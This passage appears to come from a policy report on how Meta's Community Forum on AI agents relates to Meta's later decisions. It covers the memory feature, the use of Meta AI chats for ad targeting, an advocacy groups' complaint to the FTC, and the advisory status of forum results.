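Users can tell Meta AI to remember something, and it can also pick up details from a conversation. If someone turns down an omelette because they are vegan, Meta AI can take that into account the next time they ask for a recipe. It remembers details only from one-to-one chats, and users can delete its memories at any time.

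This partly matches what participants in the forum wanted. Users have some control because they can delete memories, but participants preferred actively choosing memory to having it on by default. According to Meta's announcement, the assistant picks up details on its own and users can remove them later. There is no mention of asking users for permission first.

Meta also announced that the assistant could use information from elsewhere on Meta's apps. In Meta's example, a user asks for something fun to do with the family at the weekend, and Meta AI suggests tickets to a country music show. It bases the suggestion on the home location in the user's Facebook profile, short videos the user has watched, and its memory that the user has a partner and two children. Someone who wants an agent to remember their conversations may not expect it to know which videos they have watched. The published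 forum results don't show how participants would have felt about combining these sources.

There isn't good evidence that the forum led to the memory feature. Meta receives the survey results itself, so it could have seen them before April, but the announcement doesn't mention the forum. The release also covered none of the five countries where the forum took place. Meta says its approach to memory was informed instead by the 2023 forum, where it reports that participants overwhelmingly agreed chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it.

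The same caution applies to decisions that participants would probably have liked. Most valued the privacy and security of their data, according to CDDRL. In 2025, Meta launched Private Processing, which handles some optional AI tasks on WhatsApp, such as summarizing messages, in a secure cloud environment. Meta says nobody, including its own staff, can read the messages there, and the system doesn't store them afterward. Meta doesn't credit the forum with this either.

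### AI conversations and advertising

On October 1, 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize the content and ads they see. The change took effect on December 16 in most regions, though Meta didn't say which. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots.

Meta began notifying users on October 7, ten weeks before the change. It says people remain in control because they can adjust what they see through its ad preferences and feed controls. It also says it doesn't use conversations about certain topics, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, to show people ads, though as worded this exclusion doesn't cover recommended posts. WhatsApp conversations don't affect what people see on Meta's other apps unless they have linked their accounts.

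These controls don't keep a user's conversations with Meta AI out of ad targeting. A user can ask for fewer ads about boots, but Meta can still use the conversation about hiking. Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune, in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, that the only way to opt out was to stop using Meta AI.

Meta told Fortune that ads would not appear inside the conversations. Its privacy and data-policy manager, Christy Harris, said that people already assumed Meta was using their chats in this way, and that the company wanted to be transparent before it started. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that people confide in chatbots under an "illusion of privacy". She also worried that a chatbot might start nudging people to reveal things that make them easier to target, which was not part of the change Meta announced.

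In *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Digital Democracy and 34 other organizations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, to investigate and to make Meta suspend the change in the meantime. They also argued that companies should need adults' opt-in consent before using such conversations for advertising, and should be barred from using minors' conversations this way.

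The groups made two legal arguments. The first relies on a 2020 FTC order that requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of any new or modified practice that uses consumer data. The groups said the advertising change clearly qualifies and asked the FTC to say publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's assessment.

The groups also argued that the change was deceptive and unfair under US consumer protection law. They called it deceptive because people expect private chats with an assistant to stay out of advertising unless the company clearly tells them otherwise. Meta did announce the change in advance, so the deception claim depends largely on how clear the notice was. The groups objected that most people don't read corporate blogs and that the email to users gave only a brief update.

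The unfairness argument depends less on the notice. It requires a substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Meta could answer that anyone who objects can avoid the harm by not using Meta AI. The groups would presumably reply that people shouldn't have to give up the assistant to keep their conversations out of ad targeting. Their letter is a request from advocacy groups, not an FTC finding that Meta broke the law.

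We can't tell from the forum whether participants would have accepted the change. CDDRL's summary of the nineteen proposals mentions none about advertising. It doesn't give their exact wording, but no published account of the forum reports a result on ads.

Participants wanted transparency, and Meta told users about the change before it took effect. They also wanted consent and control, which fits badly with the lack of an opt-out. However, they were considering memory as a way to get better help from an agent. Someone could be happy for an agent to remember that they are vegan when it suggests recipes, and still object to Meta using the same conversation to choose ads.

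None of the four commitments restricted how Meta could use conversations, so the advertising change didn't break any of them. The change also isn't evidence that Meta overruled the participants, since they don't seem to have rated a proposal on the subject.

### Advisory results

Meta says it uses the results of a Community Forum to "inform" its decisions on products and policies, but its published commitments don't require it to follow a result or to explain why it rejected one.

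There are good reasons not to make the results binding. A forum of 887 people in five countries can't settle how a product should work everywhere, and participants rated general proposals rather than finished designs. Many also supported competing proposals, so someone still has to choose between them.

Meta's freedom not to explain itself is harder to justify. If it can stay silent about results it rejects, it can publicize only the ones that suit its plans, and outsiders can't tell how often the public changed Meta's mind. Meta could have addressed this by promising to respond to each finding, but it committed only to sharing "more information".

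Meta reports in more detail on its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The board's rulings on whether to remove a post are binding, but its broader recommendations, like the forum results, are not. Meta still describes specific changes it made after the board's recommendations. For example, it began giving users more detailed notices when it restricts their content after a government reports it as illegal. Meta also publishes figures on how often it notifies users when it enforces its content rules, including a 16% increase in the rate on Instagram between early 2024 and early 2025. It could report on the forums in the same way without making their results binding.

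Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, has also criticized how little the public sees of these decisions. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, published five months after the results, Siu (2025) responded to news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines. Siu wrote that a small group often decides the rules for AI behavior "behind closed doors", and that this happens across the industry.
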